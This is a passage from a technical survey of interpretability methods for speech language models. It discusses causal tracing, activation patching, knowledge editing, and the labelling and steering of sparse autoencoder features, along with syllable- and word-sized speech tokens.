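| Patch only the position that produces the answer | This position always lines up, but it can't show which speech tokens mattered |

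*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) replaces the whole recording with silence. This keeps the setup simple, but it removes every word, not just the name.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) patches the answer position to study how audio models from the Qwen and Phi-4 families use tone of voice. Swapping hidden states between two recordings should push their answers in opposite directions. This happened at the answer position in layer 26 of the Qwen model and layer 25 of Phi-4, while the same swap in the first layer had almost no effect. Replacing the hidden states at all positions gave less consistent results and could push the answer in the wrong direction, so patching more tokens is not a safe way to avoid choosing among them.

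### Tracing facts in Spirit LM

Modica and colleagues added noise to the name's tokens in Spirit LM, which represents speech as discrete units. The prompts came from Known, a collection of factual statements that an older text model, GPT-2 XL, can complete, such as "Windows Media Player is developed by". A speech synthesiser, MeloTTS, converted the prompts to speech.

Modica and colleagues accepted Whisper's 19% word error rate on these recordings because proper nouns are hard to transcribe, and they also checked difficult recordings by hand. But the names are the important part of the prompt, and if MeloTTS mispronounced some of them, Spirit LM may have failed on those facts for reasons unrelated to recall.

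Modica and Landin counted a fact as known if the answer appeared within the first five tokens that the model generated. They found that Spirit LM completed 73.9% of the prompts correctly from text but only 11.0% from speech. The average probability of the right answer was 37.8% from text and 1.8% from speech. The main comparison used 754 facts that counted as known from text, so the model probably couldn't answer the spoken version of most of them even before noise was added.

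The noise had three times the standard deviation of the subject's input vectors. The program then restored either a single hidden state or the output of the attention or feed-forward parts in a window of five layers around a given layer, and averaged the results over five random samples. For speech, forced alignment identified the subject's tokens, and the program grouped the effects by word.

| Model and input | Facts tested | Average total effect |
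|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, text | 754 known from text | 51.0 points |
| Spirit LM, text | 754 known from text | 49.0 points |
| Spirit LM, speech | 754 known from text | 1.9 points |
| Spirit LM, speech | 70 known from speech | 16.9 points |

With text input, Spirit LM's map was almost identical to that of Llama 2, the text model it started from, so speech training had evidently left the recall of written facts intact. With speech input, the effects of restoration were far smaller and more spread out, though they still rose slightly around the end of the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that speech can activate the text model's recall mechanism, but much less readily than text does.

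Modica and Landin name three possible causes that they can't separate: the artificial noise, errors in the alignment, and information missing from the discrete tokens. Modica and colleagues add that hidden states for speech and text may point in similar directions but differ in length. They tested only one model, with one collection of synthetic speech. For future work, Modica and Landin suggest adding the noise to the audio before tokenising it, or replacing the subject with a related name.

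### Does the procedure itself make the effect look weak?

Part of the gap arises because noise can't remove more probability than the correct answer started with, and that was very little when the question was spoken. A total effect of 1.9 points therefore mainly confirms that Spirit LM seldom recalls the answer to a spoken question, and gives little evidence of where recall happens when it succeeds.

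The 70 facts that the model did answer from speech are a fairer test. For these, the noise removed 16.9 points, about a third as much as for text, but Modica and Landin report that the effects of restoration were about as small as before. The largest value marked on their logarithmic scale for hidden states is about −7. If this is the natural logarithm of the effect, restoring one state recovered about 0.1 of the 16.9 points. They also describe the values as log-probabilities, so this conversion is uncertain.

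The number of tokens is a likely reason. The average prompt had 63 tokens as speech and 10 as text, and the program restored one token at one layer at a time. The noise covered the whole name, but each restoration covered a much smaller part of the name in speech than in text. This explanation is an inference from the procedure and isn't among the causes Modica and colleagues list.

For example, suppose a name takes one token in text or six in speech, and noise lowers the probability of the answer from 0.60 to 0.12 in both cases. Restoring the text token at the input recovers the full 0.48 that was lost. If the six speech tokens contribute equally and independently, restoring one of them recovers only 0.08. If the model needs most of the name to recognise it, restoring one token recovers almost nothing, even though restoring all six would recover the full 0.48.

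Grouping the effects by word may not fix this. Averaging the six effects would leave 0.08. Adding them would give 0.48 if the contributions are independent, but still almost nothing if the model needs most of the name. Modica and Landin don't specify in their method chapter how the program combines the effects.

The dilution isn't inevitable, however. When a name takes several tokens, text models have gathered much of the information at the last one by the middle layers, so restoring that single state can have a large effect. Spirit LM might do the same for spoken names, but Sternberg and colleagues' results on other interleaved models suggest that it would do so less reliably, since only about a third of spoken words were readable at their final token. In the single-token results that Modica and Landin show for one prompt, several neighbouring tokens of the subject have an effect, which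 is consistent with the information being spread across them.

The text and speech maps also differ at the end of the prompt. A spoken prompt ends with a marker that makes Spirit LM continue in text, and the model predicts the answer from that position. Restoring it had a strong effect, but Modica and Landin left it out of the averaged maps because the marker carries no factual content. In the text maps, the model predicts the answer from the last word of the prompt, which they kept. The "last token" row therefore shows the position that predicts the answer in the text maps but not in the speech maps.

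Two further experiments could test the dilution. One would restore all the tokens of a name together and compare the result with restoring an equal number of tokens elsewhere in the prompt. The other would use only text, giving Spirit LM written names split into single letters and restoring one letter at a time. If the effect shrinks there too, token size is at least partly responsible for the dilution in speech.

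### How many tokens does a word need?

If the tokens of a word share its information, a model might work without some of them. Xiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on two audio models in *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?*. Qwen2-Audio takes continuous features, and Kimi-Audio takes both continuous features and discrete tokens, so neither result comes from a model that takes only discrete units.

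They used forced alignment to find each word's tokens, then reduced each word to a fixed number of tokens at one layer. They either kept tokens at regular intervals and dropped the rest, or divided the word into equal parts and averaged the tokens in each. The models then had to transcribe the recording. Because the models sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, the scores below cap the errors for each recording at its number of words.

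| Layer of Qwen2-Audio | Word error rate, dropping to two tokens per word | Word error rate, averaging to two tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 33.5% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| 25 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Without any reduction, the error rate was 1.65%. In the early layers, two tokens are far too few to identify a word. Averaging also works much better than dropping at layers 10 and 20, so the dropped tokens must have contained information that the remaining ones lacked. This supports the idea that restoring a single token should achieve little in these layers. Kimi-Audio showed the same pattern, with an error rate of 46.9% at layer 10 and 1.5% at layer 25 when each word was averaged into one token.

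In the last layers, the tokens seem almost interchangeable. Xiang and colleagues merged neighbouring tokens by similarity instead of by word, and at layer 30 of Qwen2-Audio they reduced the sequence to 5.2% of its length without raising the error rate. Some of the merged tokens covered four or five words.

Xiang and colleagues interpret this as extreme redundancy, and they found that tokens within a word become more alike in deeper layers. But the positions where the model generates its transcript can still attend to the full audio in all the layers before the reduction. By layer 30, these positions may already contain all the information required for the transcript, in which case removing audio tokens would do no harm even if every token were distinct. Deleting all the audio tokens at that layer would help show which explanation is right.

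A token may be important even if removing it in a late layer changes nothing, because the model may have used it in an earlier layer.

### Editing a fact through speech

If tracing finds where a model recalls a fact, changing the weights there should change the answer. Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2-Audio, again with continuous features as input. At the start of the audio encoder, they added noise to the stretch of features that contained the subject, then restored nine neighbouring layers at a time.

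On one of Chung and colleagues' two sets of facts, restoration worked best in layers 25 to 31 of the audio encoder, with another peak later in the language model. The first word of the subject had the largest effect, whereas in text models the subject's last token usually does. They conclude that the encoder and the language model store facts jointly.

The tracing results don't establish this. The noise enters before the encoder, which has to pass on the country's name whether or not it stores any facts about capitals. Restoring the encoder's late layers gives the language model a clean version of the name, which would bring back the answer even if the fact were stored entirely in the language model.

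To edit a fact, they treated one weight matrix $W$ as a table that turns a vector $k$ for the subject into a vector that leads to the answer. A spoken word covers many frames, so $k$ is the average over the frames of the subject's first or last word. If $v$ is the vector that would lead to the new answer, the change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\,k^\top (kk^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the change small. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k$ shows that the output moves a fraction $\lVert k\rVert^2/(\lVert k\rVert^2+\lambda)$ of the way to $v$. With $\lVert k\rVert^2 = 9$ and $\lambda = 1$, for example, it moves 90% of the way.

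The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer, how often it still did so for rephrased questions, and how often it kept the old answers to similar questions about other subjects. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

| Part edited | New answer | Rephrased question | Other subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 24.4% | 76.2% | 29.1 |
| Audio encoder | 78.2% | 66.5% | 70.3% | 71.4 |
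| Language model | 79.7% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 64.1 |
| Both | 95.2% | 78.7% | 64.7% | 77.6 |

These edits changed one layer in each part, and Chung and colleagues reset the model after every fact, so the scores don't show that a model can hold many edits at once. When they edited several layers in both parts, the overall score was 79.7 with resetting and 60.9 without it. For 300 of the 500 facts, they also hadn't checked whether the model already knew the answer, so some of the edits may have taught it an answer instead of replacing one.

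A successful edit to the encoder is open to the same doubt as the tracing, because it may change how the encoder represents the spoken word "France" rather than the model's stored information about France. The language model would then receive something closer to another name. Asking the edited model about France's currency, or asking for France's capital in writing, would reveal this, but the test on other subjects wouldn't.

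The scores reported by Chung and colleagues only partly support their claim that tracing is a useful guide to which layers to edit. For the subject's last word, the three language-model layers with the largest traced effects were, in descending order, 12, 10 and 8. Editing them gave scores of 56.5, 57.6 and 63.9 respectively, so the layer with the largest traced effect gave the worst result.

Encoder edits of this kind would be hard to transfer to Spirit LM. Its encoder passes on only one of 501 units per frame, so a small change to a vector either has no effect on the language model or switches the frame to a different unit, which also occurs in many other words.

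### Patching speech recognisers

Activation patching can also show which parts of a network cause a mistake. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied it to Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, which both process speech as continuous features. They synthesised 700 sentences in which one word was unlikely in its context but sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

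For each of these errors, they replaced the output of one component of the network with the output that it gives for white noise, or with a mixture of the two:

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{speech}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}.$$

This kind of damage often corrected a wrongly transcribed word. Changes to the encoder fixed 85.0% of Whisper's errors and 68.1% of Qwen2-Audio's, and changes to the decoder fixed 82.4% and 58.6%, respectively. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains information about which words fit the context, and that this information can override the sound.

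The percentages probably overstate how precisely the researchers located the cause. They tried components throughout the network, and a sentence seems to count as fixed if any of them worked, which gives each error many chances to be fixed. They also patched only sentences that the models had got wrong, so the figures don't show how many correct words the same changes would spoil. Still, if the encoder contained only the sounds, disrupting it should rarely produce the right word.

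This also matters for models built on units, because HuBERT's transformer uses the surrounding speech too. If it is biased toward likely words, as Whisper's encoder is, the units for "lice" could already resemble those for "rice" before they reach the language model. Tracing inside the language model would then miss the cause. Glazer and colleagues didn't test HuBERT, so this is only a possibility.

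They had more success in locating the cause of another fault. Whisper sometimes repeats a word or phrase over and over, and they collected 102 recordings in English and Japanese that tend to trigger this. They replaced the outputs of different parts of the decoder with those from a recording that didn't cause repetition. This only made a difference in cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the audio. Replacing its output in layer 23 stopped 76% of the repetitions, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing only one attention head in layer 18, out of 640 in the decoder, suppressed 78.1%. These experiments trace the fault to a part of the network, but they don't show which sounds in the recording set off the repetition.

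## Can internal features be named when the tokens cannot be read?

Patching can show that a hidden state affects an answer, but it copies the whole vector, which may represent a sound, a voice and a prediction of the next word at once. A sparse autoencoder splits the vector into a few active features from a large learned set. If the features had names, a researcher could describe what a model represents at a given position without reading its tokens. In text models, the names come from the words on which a feature is active, but in speech models a person or another model has to listen to recordings to name a feature.

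### Splitting a hidden state into features

A single number in a hidden state seldom has a clear meaning. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so each dimension contributes to several unrelated features.

A sparse autoencoder typically has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, but only a few can be active at once. It computes the features' activations $z$ from the hidden state $h$ and then rebuilds $h$ from them:

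$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In the TopK version, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to 0. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2$. Another version, described in *Position* (2025), has no fixed $k$ and adds a penalty on the activations, so training minimises

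$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

Each feature has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the autoencoder has four features. To simplify the arithmetic, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the biases are 0. The hidden state is (3.1, 3.9).

| Feature | Direction | Activation |
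|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.10 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3.90 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.98 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.14 |

With $k = 1$, only feature 3 stays active. The reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.99, 3.98), and the squared error is 0.02. If hidden states point in this direction whenever the speaker laughs, "laughter" is a good name for feature 3. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so a feature may not match anything that people have a word for.

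### Listening instead of reading

Researchers name a feature in a text model by finding the tokens that activate it most and reading them in context. If the tokens are "2019", "1936" and "1987", the feature probably stands for years. An autoencoder can have thousands of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. Researchers then test whether each label predicts which new examples activate the feature.

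In a speech model, the same list might be 71, 12 and 305. The researcher has to find the matching moments in the recordings, decide how much to play, and listen. At 25 tokens per second, one token covers 40 milliseconds, which is too short for a listener to recognise much. A one-second clip is easier to recognise, but it contains 25 tokens and perhaps three words, any of which could have activated the feature.

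*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) used one-second clips to label features of CosyVoice3. CosyVoice3's language model receives written text and generates 25 speech tokens per second, using tokens from a tokeniser trained with transcripts. The paper gives the number of layers as both 28 and 24. The correct number is almost certainly 24, because the final layer is number 23 and CosyVoice2, which uses the same base model (Qwen2.5-0.5B), has 24 layers (Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues, 2026, *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*).

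Each hidden state has 896 numbers. The autoencoder for each layer has 16,384 features, of which 50 are active per token, and was trained on about 250 million tokens. For each feature, Koriagin and colleagues found the 20 positions with the highest activations. They called it an audio feature if at least 16 of these were speech tokens, a text feature if at most four were speech tokens, and a mixed feature otherwise.

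Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that accepts text and audio, wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. It received the marked token with its surrounding text for a text feature, clips centred on the active token for an audio feature, and both for a mixed feature.

Mixed features were most common in the middle of the network, reaching 47.3% at layer 12. At layer 20, 74.3% of features were audio features and only 4.1% were mixed. Part of this audio majority may come from the greater number of speech tokens, since a feature active at random positions would usually count as an audio feature. In the final layer, 83.1% were text features. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the model returns to a text-like representation there, but they also note that the sequences recorded at that layer were much shorter. Every layer of a transformer normally processes the same positions, so the shift toward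 text features may come from how they collected the data.

### How well the labels predict activations

The same Gemini model tested each label by rating, from 0 to 10, how well other examples matched it. Some of these examples activated the labelled feature and others came from different features. Koriagin and colleagues summarise the ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen example from the first group gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one from the second, with ties counting as half.

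Suppose three clips that activate the feature get ratings of 9, 6 and 3, and three other clips get 5, 2 and 1. The activating clip has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

At layer 20, the AUROC was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed features. Gemini therefore ranked a pair of clips correctly only about 65% of the time with an audio label, and did little better than guessing with a mixed label.

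The audio features may be meaningful despite their lower scores. For a text feature, Gemini gets the exact token marked, such as "2019", which is easy to identify as a year, but for an audio feature it gets a full second of sound and only the information that the relevant moment is near the middle. Even a correct label such as "the sound k" can score lower, because a k may also occur by chance in clips that don't activate the feature. A score of 0.653 could therefore come from a wrong label, a feature that responds to several different things, or a model that can't detect the difference between the clips. Mixed features are also harder to label because one sentence has to describe both the text and the sound, and Koriagin and colleagues found that many of them seemed to combine several properties.

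The individual features they list do better than these averages:

| Type | Label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Four-digit years | 1.00 |
| Text | "British" in a description of the speaker's accent | 1.00 |
| Audio | The sound k | 1.00 |
| Audio | Human laughter | 0.75 |
| Mixed | The word "middle", written or spoken | 1.00 |
| Mixed | Stutters and false starts | 1.00 |

The comparison examples came from other features, so a label such as "the sound k" could get a perfect score of 1.00 against clips of laughter and vowels even if the feature did not distinguish k from g. Gemini both wrote and scored the labels, so it could also make the same mistake twice. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model for both tasks may inflate the results. A speech-only model would have no text features, so every label would have to come from audio.

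### Turning a feature up or down

A label describes when a feature is active, not what the feature does. To test its effect, Koriagin and colleagues changed the activation while the model was generating speech. For one feature $j$, they replaced $z_j$ with

$$z'_j = z_j + \alpha \bar{Z}_j,$$

where $\bar{Z}_j$ is a typical scale for that feature's activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The decoder then turned the altered activations back into a hidden state, and the model continued from there. This is called steering. They steered three features at layer 20 and averaged the results over 40 voices and 10 texts.

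| Label | Measure | Turned down | Unchanged | Turned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter-like sounds | Probability of laughter | – | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Cues to the speaker's gender | Probability that the speaker is male | 0.944 | 0.629 | 0.063 |
| Speech rate | Duration of voiced speech | 10.57 s | 3.96 s | 2.75 s |

These changes are large and match the labels, but they required strong steering, with $\alpha$ at 60 for laughter and at 50 or −50 for the other two. The model may therefore have been in a state it never reaches by itself. At layer 20, the autoencoder reconstructs only 82% of the variation in the hidden states, the lowest share of any layer. No feature captures the other 18%, so it can't be named or steered this way.

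Koriagin and colleagues say that changing the speaking rate preserves the spoken words, but they don't give a word error rate. Verdini and colleagues measured the word error rate when they slowed CosyVoice2's speech by adding the same vector at every step, without a sparse autoencoder. At a strong setting, speech slowed from 3.44 to 2.13 words per second, but the word error rate rose from 7.3% to 55.3%. Much gentler steering left the words almost intact.

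### An effect doesn't prove the label

The steering results show that these features influence the voice, but a different label might fit them just as well. Women's voices are usually higher than men's, so the "gender" feature might represent pitch. Turning it up would still make a classifier more likely to label the voice female. Recordings of women with low voices and men with high voices would help settle this, because a pitch feature should respond to the high-voiced men.

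The same problem arises with emotion. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) generated the same sentences in the same voices with and without an emotion, rather than labelling features from clips. For each emotion, they picked the six features that were active in the most additional sentences compared with neutral speech. The six anger features were active in every angry sentence and in none of the neutral ones. This supports the label "anger", but a feature for high, loud speech could also pass the test if the angry sentences were higher and louder than the neutral ones. When they turned up one emotion-related feature by itself, the average pitch rose by 23 Hz and the speech became louder.

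Twenty listeners rated, from 0 to 5, how accurately the steered speech conveyed the emotion. The six selected features scored 3.22 and six random features scored 1.82, so the selection clearly mattered. But a much simpler method, which adds the average difference between emotional and neutral hidden states, scored 3.10. The automatic measure of emotion was a poor substitute for listeners because it hardly separated the selected features from the random ones, which scored 0.912 and 0.892 for anger.

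Koriagin and colleagues' three successes also can't show how often a label predicts the effect of steering. They chose features partly by steering candidates and measuring the results, which would have excluded features whose labels suggested an effect that didn't appear. They list no label score for any of the three. The "human laughter" feature that scored 0.75, for instance, isn't the one they used to produce laughter.

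A feature can also be labelled correctly but have little effect on the model's output. Verdini and colleagues could tell slow from fast speech at almost every layer of three text-to-speech models, but could change the rate only by steering in the middle layers.

### Checking labels against random directions and human listeners

Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, tested labels more strictly. They tested 500 features from layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS, an Alibaba text-to-speech model, and 500 random directions in the same layer's hidden states. They also tested 500 directions from principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions in which the vectors vary most.

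Another Gemini model labelled each direction from five recordings that activated it and five that didn't. It then took three tests. In the first, it didn't see the label and had to find the one recording among eleven that didn't activate the direction. In the second, it used the label to sort 20 new recordings. The third compared the label with labels written in a second attempt and from different recordings.

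| Directions | Found the odd one out | Sorted recordings correctly | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 43% | 63% | 92 of 500 |
| Random | 25% | 60% | 17 of 500 |
| PCA | 8% | 50% | 1 of 500 |
| Guessing | 9% | 50% | – |

On the sorting test, random directions did almost as well as learned features, probably because any direction puts recordings in some order, and those at one end often share something audible, such as a type of voice. A label that predicts activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate feature for the property named in the label. The odd-one-out test separated learned features from random directions much better.

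Human listeners then used the labels to sort recordings for 50 features that had passed the automatic tests and 50 that had failed. They were right 64.4% of the time for features that had passed and 51.0% for those that had failed, compared with 50% for guessing. So the tests pick out better labels, but even those often didn't help listeners much.

Diwan and colleagues also steered with features that predicted particular properties of speech. Steering with the two best predictors of a recording's duration barely changed the duration, but at a later layer, steering with two poor predictors of spectral brightness did change the brightness. Random directions also predicted well, but steering with them had almost no effect. Among the six models tested, steering with learned features worked better in Qwen3-TTS and two Fish Audio models than in CosyVoice2, and it severely degraded the speech of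 Higgs TTS 3.

### The length of the clip affects the name

Of the 92 Qwen3-TTS features that passed, 72 described a kind of voice, such as a deep male narrator or a breathy female storyteller. The CosyVoice3 labels included many individual sounds, such as k and "ing". This difference could come from the models or from the recordings used for labelling. Diwan and colleagues used whole utterances, which each keep the same voice throughout but contain almost every common speech sound. A feature for k would be hard to name from them, because the recordings that did not activate it strongly would probably also contain a k.

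Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, used whole recordings to label internal features of Qwen2-Audio, which takes continuous audio input. They argue that single audio tokens are too short to contain a meaningful sound, so they ranked recordings by the feature's average activation multiplied by the share of tokens on which it was active. Suppose two recordings have 100 tokens each. If the feature has an activation of 10 on two tokens of the first, that recording scores 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. If it has an activation of 1 on 60 tokens of the second, that recording scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The ranking favours recordings in which the feature is active for a long time, so it suits rain or music better than consonants.

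An audio model captioned the four highest-ranked recordings for each feature, and a text model summarised the captions as a name. Experts rated 50 of these names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names of individual numbers in the hidden state. But they judged each name by listening to the most representative recordings, so a high rating shows that the name fits those recordings, not that the feature is inactive when the named sound is absent.

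### Features in the encoder

In a model built on units, part of the computation happens before the language model starts. Aparin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of HuBERT and of Whisper's encoder, with 6,144 features per layer and 50 active per frame.

They first checked whether a second training run from a different random start would find the same features. Two features matched if they were active on mostly the same examples. Overlap is the number of examples that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one. If one feature is active on 100 examples, another on 80, and both on 60, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5.

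| HuBERT layer | Features found again in a second run | Features also found in Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 29% | 2% |
| 7 | 48% | 1% |
| 10 | 70% | 2% |
| 12 | 51% | 3% |

Aparin and colleagues summarise the result as more than 50% stability across training runs, but for HuBERT this holds only in the last two layers in the table. Many names in the earlier layers would therefore apply to only one training run. Names also can't be carried over from one encoder to another, since HuBERT and Whisper share almost no features.

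To see how many features a single sound involves, Aparin and colleagues used recordings of people saying letters of the alphabet and removed features one by one, starting with those most useful for recognising "A". The letter became almost unrecognisable after they had removed 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, while the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% had been removed. They present this as evidence that the features separate the vowels, and it does show some separation, but it also means that no single feature stands for "A". Erasing a speaker's accent took about 2,000 features. In text models, they note, removing a few tens of features can erase a concept such as gender or occupation.

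Individual features can still be associated with a phoneme. Researchers named a feature after a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. In 89% of frames for HuBERT and 92% for Whisper, at least one active feature was named after the correct phoneme. But up to 50 features are active in each frame, so the correct name may appear alongside many wrong ones, and the names can't be read as a transcript.

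Automatic captions worked badly for speech. The captioning model was trained mainly on music and other sounds, and it described a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". This was presumably true of the clips, but it left out the syllable they shared.

Steering features was useful even without reliable names for them. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain only noise or music. Changing the 100 features that best predicted this mistake reduced false detections from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

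These features describe HuBERT's vectors before clustering, so some may not affect the units the language model receives. Switching a feature off and counting how many units change would test this, but Aparin and colleagues didn't do so.

### Accent in codec tokens

A codec's features can be studied after quantisation, so that they describe information the tokens contain. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for accent information in EnCodec, DAC, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer. They summed the codebook entries for each frame, averaged the sums over each recording, and trained sparse autoencoders on these averages. They then used a classifier to distinguish American from British accents, once from the averages and once from the sparse features.

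They use the difference between the two scores to measure interpretability. SpeechTokenizer had an F1 score of 92.4 out of 100 from the averages, and lost between 4.5 and 6.3 points when only a few features could be active. A version of EnCodec scored 80.2 and lost between 15.6 and 20.4 points. The loss measures how well a few features preserve the accent information, not whether a person could understand those features.

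Part of the gap may come from the number of active features, which Wang and colleagues set to 5% of the vector's length. That gives 52 for SpeechTokenizer but only 7 for EnCodec, and they acknowledge that this may affect the comparison. This setting doesn't affect the comparison between versions of EnCodec, because their vectors all have the same length. The version with the lowest bitrate, which uses the fewest codebooks, lost only 7.1 to 9.7 points.

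Wang and colleagues also tested whether the information about accent lies in which features are active or in how strongly they are active. If the activations are (0, 3, 0, 0, 5), the positions alone are (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and the sorted strengths alone are (5, 3). With the smallest autoencoder, Mimi lost 8.1 points when the classifier had only the positions and 38.9 when it had only the strengths, while EnCodec lost 39.1 and 19.6. Names should therefore be more useful for Mimi than for EnCodec, because a list of named features records which ones are active but not how strongly. Wang and colleagues didn't try to name any features. Because they averaged each recording over time, their features are better suited to describing the whole recording than a particular sound in it.

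## Would other kinds of tokens make speech models easier to explain?

HuBERT units are hard to inspect because they have no readable labels, a word spans several of them, and the units for the same word vary between recordings. They also mix some information about voice and tone with the speech sounds. Developers have tried to change all of these properties, usually to improve performance, but improving one can make another worse.

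Phoneme labels are readable and good for learning words, but they require a transcript and lose most of the information about the voice. In *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?*, Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux (2022) trained the same kind of language model on HuBERT units and on phoneme labels assigned to each frame by forced alignment. With phoneme labels, the model gave real words a higher probability than invented ones 92.2% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the best set of HuBERT units. A classifier identified which of 40 people was speaking 68.4% of the time from those HuBERT units, but only 10.0% of the time from phoneme labels.

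### Syllable-sized units

In *SyllableLM*, Baade, Peng and Harwath (2024) merge a speech network's vectors into longer, syllable-like units without using transcripts. Their lowest rate is 5 units and 60 bits per second, or 12 bits per unit, which is enough for 4,096 different units. At 5 units per second, Spirit LM's training data would have about 1.4 speech units per text token instead of 5. Baade and colleagues report that their language model matched or beat leading speech language models with 30 times less training compute and ran four times faster.

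A syllable is long enough for a listener to recognise, so a researcher could name a unit by listening to clips that contain little more than one syllable. Some confusions between words might also be easier to spot. "Niger" usually has two syllables and "Nigeria" four, so a tokeniser that separated the syllables should give the two words sequences of different lengths. But English has thousands of syllables, so there would be far more units to name than there are phonemes, and producing fewer units per second doesn't guarantee that two speakers get the same unit for the same syllable.

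*Sylber* (2024) also learns syllable-sized representations from raw audio, and claims "promising potential for interpretable and efficient speech tokenization". The claim is plausible because Sylber's segments match syllables well, but that match does not by itself explain a model's answers. The representations did worse on some tasks in SUPERB, a standard set of speech tests, which the paper attributes to the simple structure Sylber imposes on them.

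### Word-sized tokens without a codebook

In *Generative Spoken Language Model based on continuous word-sized audio tokens* (2023), Algayres, Adi and colleagues cut speech every 200 milliseconds and turn each piece into one continuous vector. A second network, trained together with the language model, converts this "acoustic" vector into a "lexical" one. This step is necessary because pieces that sound alike can have different meanings.

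The language model has no list of tokens to choose from, so it learns contrastively, as CPC does. It has to predict the next three vectors instead of just one, because it could often predict the next piece from the end of the current one without learning anything about words.

The model did about as well as one trained on HuBERT units. It gave real words the higher score 68.5% of the time, compared with 70.4% for the HuBERT model, and listeners rated its speech slightly more natural. It also used much less memory, so 162 one-minute recordings fit on a graphics card that could hold only 34 with HuBERT units. But when Algayres and colleagues restricted it to the most likely continuations, it produced gibberish, whereas the HuBERT model produced simple, intelligible sentences.

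They also tested what the vectors represent. For the first column below, they paired the pieces of speech whose vectors were most similar and calculated the percentage of phonemes that differed. "Bag" and "beg", for example, differ in one of three phonemes, or 33%. The other columns show how often a word's vector was closer to that of a word with a related meaning, or with the same part of speech, than to that of an unrelated word. Guessing would score 50%.

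| Pieces and vectors | Phonemes that differ | Meaning | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms, acoustic | 34.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 200 ms, lexical | 48.0% | 55.1% | 60.2% |
| True words, acoustic | 16.2% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| True words, lexical | 22.7% | 65.6% | 75.6% |

Algayres and colleagues call the vectors interpretable because the acoustic ones reflect sounds and the lexical ones also reflect meaning and grammar. That is true on average, but with 200-millisecond pieces the meaning score is barely above chance. A researcher who labelled a piece by its closest match in a transcribed recording would also get many phonemes wrong. Cutting the speech at true word boundaries helps a great deal, but finding those boundaries requires a transcript.

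The vectors also almost never repeat, even though Algayres and colleagues round them before passing them to the language model. A label for one vector would therefore usually apply to only one moment in one recording, whereas a label for a HuBERT unit applies wherever that unit occurs.

One advantage of this model is that it generates speech by choosing each new token from a store of real pieces of speech. A researcher could trace a token to its source recording and, if that recording has a transcript, read the word spoken there, although this wouldn't explain why the model chose that token.

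### Grouping units into patches

*Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (Lu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) keeps HuBERT units but groups them into patches. A small encoder turns the units in each patch into one vector. The main network processes these vectors together with text tokens, and a small decoder predicts the individual units that come next.

The simplest patches contain four units, or 160 milliseconds of speech, so there are 6.25 patches per second. Another version uses forced alignment to make one patch per word, with separate patches for silence. This requires an aligner whenever the model runs, so Lu and colleagues also trained a version that gradually switches from word patches to patches of four units during training.

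The models were tested on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the sensible ending for a short passage from four options. All the models had the same computing budget.

| Patches | Spoken passages | Written passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Four units | 44.3% | 51.1% |
| One per word | 42.7% | 51.7% |
| Words first, then four units | 45.5% | 52.2% |

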